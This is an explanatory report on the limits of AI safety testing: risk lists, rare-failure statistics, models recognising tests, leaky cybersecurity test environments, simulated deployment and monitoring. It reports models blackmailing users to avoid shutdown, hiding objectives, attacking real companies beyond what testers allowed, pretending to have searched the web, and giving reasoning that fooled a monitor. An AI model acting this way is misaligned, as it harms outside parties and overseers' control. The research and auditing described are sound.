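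User reports give a rough idea of how much misbehavior is hard to categorize. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into 14 categories. The second most common label is "other misalignment", on 43.1% of the complaints, while "reward hacking" is on only 6.0%. The complaints are unverified and come mostly from places where programmers gather. A complaint can also have several labels, so some of the 43.1% may fit a named category too. Still, such a common catch-all label suggests that the named categories leave out much of what users object to.

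### Searching without a list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of risks with a duty to look for others. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other systemic risks a model could create, considering public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code also calls for some open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior. The duty to look for other risks is hard to check. A regulator can easily see that a company has skipped one of the four named risks, but if the company reports finding no others, the regulator has to judge whether it searched hard enough.

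One experiment suggests what a thorough search requires. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to please the program that had scored its answers in training. This included satisfying the program's odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers had invented 52 of these preferences. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its training data and internal workings all found the objective, one of them in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

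Outside testers are often in the position of the fourth team. The other three teams also knew that something was wrong, an advantage real auditors lack. Their success shows that people can find an objective that isn't on any list, but not how long to keep looking when a model may not have one.

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of the search by using one language model as an auditor. The auditor takes a short instruction, such as to see whether the tested model will deceive its employer, then invents a situation, plays the people in it and simulates the tools. A second model scores the conversation. Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and found cases of deception, resistance to oversight and help with misuse. It also found a behavior that few people would have put on a list, in which some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing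 even when the supposed offense was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

Petri is only partly open, because people write the starting instructions and the second model scores conversations under a few dozen fixed headings. A behavior that fits none of the headings may appear without affecting any score, although a person who reads the conversation can still notice it. The tested models may also recognize that the situation is artificial.

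Researchers continue to find new failures by constructing scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling and coaching whistleblowers. In the previous year's experiments, some models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Gray Swan widens the search by paying members of the public to attack models. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Competitors supply attacks that the company's staff might not have thought of, but a contest still needs a rule for what counts as a success.

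### The case for lists

The hidden-objective experiment is also a good argument for fixed lists. Four teams examined the same model, and whether they found the problem depended on their access. If a regulator had relied on a single team, its decision could have depended on which team it chose. AILuminate also has random error, but it tests every system the same way, so buyers can compare products and developers can compare versions.

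A fixed list also provides the agreed test that enforceable rules need. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from AILuminate if its developer tunes it to refuse the listed topics selectively, or advertises a grade for a version that wasn't tested. An open search has no natural end. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic wrote that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

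As with image benchmarks, these arguments support using a fixed list but not treating it as complete. Testers can use the same list for every model, spend part of their time searching beyond it, and add what they find to the next version. Sycophancy got its own benchmark in roughly this way. Adding a harm can be slow, even when it is well known. In early 2025, Ghosh and colleagues named bias as a gap in AILuminate and described a pilot test that compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender. Bias often becomes visible only across many answers, so it can't simply be added as a thirteenth hazard to a test that judges one response at a time.

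## The assumption that behavior in tests predicts behavior in deployment

Even a test that covered every possible harm would be useful only if the model behaved the same way after its release. Researchers inherited the assumption that it will from the earliest recognition programs. The assumption holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use and the system treats a test case like any other input. Nobody had to check the second condition for a program that reads digits, because it can't tell a test digit from a customer's, but a language model can often tell a test from real use. Testers of models that use software tools have also assumed that nothing a model does during a test affects the outside world, and in 2026 that assumption failed too.

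The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and behavior in the real world. It cites research on models given extra training to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

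### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets through 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure. If each conversation independently has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

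Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 conversations it gives a limit of 0.03%, much tighter than the Hoeffding margin of 1.4 points, which has to cover every possible test result. But the table assumes that people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, and 0.03% of those is 30,000.

| Test conversations, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
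|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The limit applies only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the graders notice every failure.

Most safety tests don't try to resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), points out that testers write prompts by hand, generate them, or choose ones that are likely to cause failures. Such prompts are good for finding failures, but the failure rate on them doesn't directly estimate the rate in real use.

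### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer in the test might produce a harmful one once in every thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test and use the highest values to predict what will happen with many more prompts.

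They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, which open-set researchers used to draw the boundaries of classes, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $s$ should fall along a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > s) \approx as + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the most dangerous of $n$ prompts, they set the share to $1/n$ and solve for $s$. The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

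For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as a power of ten, the probability has gone from an exponent of −6 to −4, which is two-thirds as large. Among 10,000 prompts the exponent should then be about −2.7, a probability of 0.2%. The highest probability should be 1.7% among 100,000 prompts and 6.5% among a million. Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

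Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the method, a developer who has seen no failures would have no estimate.

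The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line, which may not hold in a small test. They also assume, as Hoeffding's inequality does, that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and that people may find new uses for it. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million a day is a 100,000-fold increase.

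### Models that recognize tests

Distribution shift usually affects a system by accident, as when digit readers were given the students' crossed sevens, and adding such cases to the test reveals the problem. But a language model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This can happen even if the test covers the right topics in the right proportions, and adding more test cases of the same kind won't reveal it.

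In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The best AUROC, a measure of how well a model separated the two, was 83%. For transcripts of agents at work, the best was 95%.

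*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with newer models and tests. On its 746 transcripts, the AUROC of the 12 models ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open-weight models were better at detecting tests.

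OpenAI's researchers had an advantage over both teams because they could use private ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

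These detection rates are high enough to make a test almost useless if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognized 98.9% of tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, it would misbehave in 0.011% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations, a rate 86 times as high. GPT-5.2's detection rates would allow this, but nobody has shown that it behaves this way.

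### Doubts about the measurements

A model that recognizes a test transcript when asked might not have wondered about it otherwise, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. They note that the question may also make the model suspicious. This doesn't affect the AUROC if suspicion rises equally for all transcripts, but it does if suspicion rises more for ambiguous ones. A model could also give a false answer on purpose, and nobody has tested for that.

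The results also depend on how the questions and the real conversations are chosen. Needham's team chose its five questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1. For some other models, *EvalDetectBench* got an AUROC up to 8 points higher by choosing questions for each model separately. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most convincing, regardless of which company made the judging model. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, so a ranking of models by evaluation awareness can change with the mix of transcripts.

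Researchers can also look for signs that a model knows it is being tested without asking it. Williams and colleagues had a monitor read GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, it explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how someone might be checking or grading its work in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. This method avoids leading questions, but it detects only awareness that the model writes down.

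A model's answers may not show whether it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. In each model's internal activity, they found a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 70%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty gave no sign of awareness. The internal pattern and the written signs of awareness also barely agreed on individual prompts. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation between them was no higher than a randomly chosen pattern produced.

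That could mean that models often detect a test without mentioning it, or that the internal pattern partly reflects something else. The ordinary prompts came from real chats and the others from published benchmarks, so they differed in style and subject as well as in purpose. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, the models mentioned testing more often, which suggests that the pattern is at least partly related to detecting tests.

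### Whether recognition changes behavior

The best evidence that awareness of being tested matters comes from experiments that strengthen or suppress a model's internal signals of that awareness. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, several teams have done this and found that the models' behavior in safety tests changed. The experiments show that awareness can affect behavior, but not how much it distorts an ordinary test result, because suppressing a signal may also disturb other things in the model.

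An outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Heidari and colleagues cite this case from the 2026 system card, the report Anthropic published with the model.

Better tests may help. Most of the signs GPT-5.2 noticed were crude, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how reliably future systems could recognize well-designed tests.

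A model might behave well in a test because someone is watching, which makes it look safer than it is, or behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In 2026, models in cybersecurity tests attacked real companies while describing the companies as part of an exercise.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Cybersecurity tests often give a model a fictional target and secret information to steal from it. Because the test requires an attack, testers run the model without the safeguards that normally block such behavior and rely on the test environment to contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the environment failed to contain the model. The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. The instructions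 also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Published malicious software, then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the whole internet | Entered an outside system, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real |
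| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed user records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside system after failing to abandon the task |

Claude Opus 4.7 had found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the company's website was reachable from the test network. This is Reiter's domain closure assumption, applied to computers instead of teachers. The model treated every system it could reach as part of the exercise, which would have been correct if the testers had sealed the environment as they thought they had.

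Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real, the model acknowledged this more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the repeated runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

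In July, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought it should not have based such a strong claim on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also says that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have biased its models toward concluding that they are in one.

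Other developers had similar incidents. Gold quotes Meta's explanation, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that a testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. The report says Irregular was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incidents are therefore not independent evidence of how often test environments leak, though Irregular's involvement doesn't explain what the models did once they were online.

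Fixing the configuration would not have prevented every case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the Meta incident with one at OpenAI, where an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions.

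Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behavior this severe. The company already knew about milder forms of both problems, but it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one and run it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

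These figures are hard to interpret because the new exercise is a simulation, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Testers would need either a perfect simulation or real victims to learn what a model does when it is convinced that its victims are real.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues try to make tests realistic by using conversations that people had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders count how often these replies show each kind of misbehavior, and the researchers use the results to forecast how the new model will behave after release. Once it is released, they check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations.

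The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool. The method largely solved the problem of models recognizing tests, at least for GPT-5.2. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types of misbehavior that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had changed little.

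The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of 1,700. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which they expect they can reduce.

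Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had no special help, a model trying to pick out the real transcript was fooled only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, this rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would give.

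Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Public data are therefore a usable substitute for private data in forecasts about ordinary chats, though the researchers didn't test this for agents.

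Past conversations can't cover everything people will do with a more capable model, and tests built from them are still limited by sample size. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests because it examines real use. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million would occur about ten times on the first day. Those ten would be hard to find, because a monitor that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would also produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. The same base-rate problem made website fingerprinting unreliable. The method of Jones and colleagues could give an earlier warning, because it can detect a rising probability of failure before a failure happens.

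A model's own account of what it is doing can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can stop a model mid-task caught the incidents reliably, but Anthropic designed them to detect attempts to leave a test environment, so this result is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of failure.

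Developers can learn what to look for from each other's incident reports. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The review found three incidents that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. In August, staff found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organization investigating the incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find any of them.

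Bengio and colleagues note that several governments have introduced formal reporting systems, but so recently that there is little evidence yet on how well they work. The lack of reports and monitoring also makes it hard to tell whether companies' other safety measures reduce risk.

Even complete reports would not give a failure rate, which also requires knowing how many times a failure could have happened. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. But the search covered many kinds of activity besides cybersecurity tests, and most of the transcripts may never have given a model a chance to attack a real system, so the risk can't be taken as four in 481 million.
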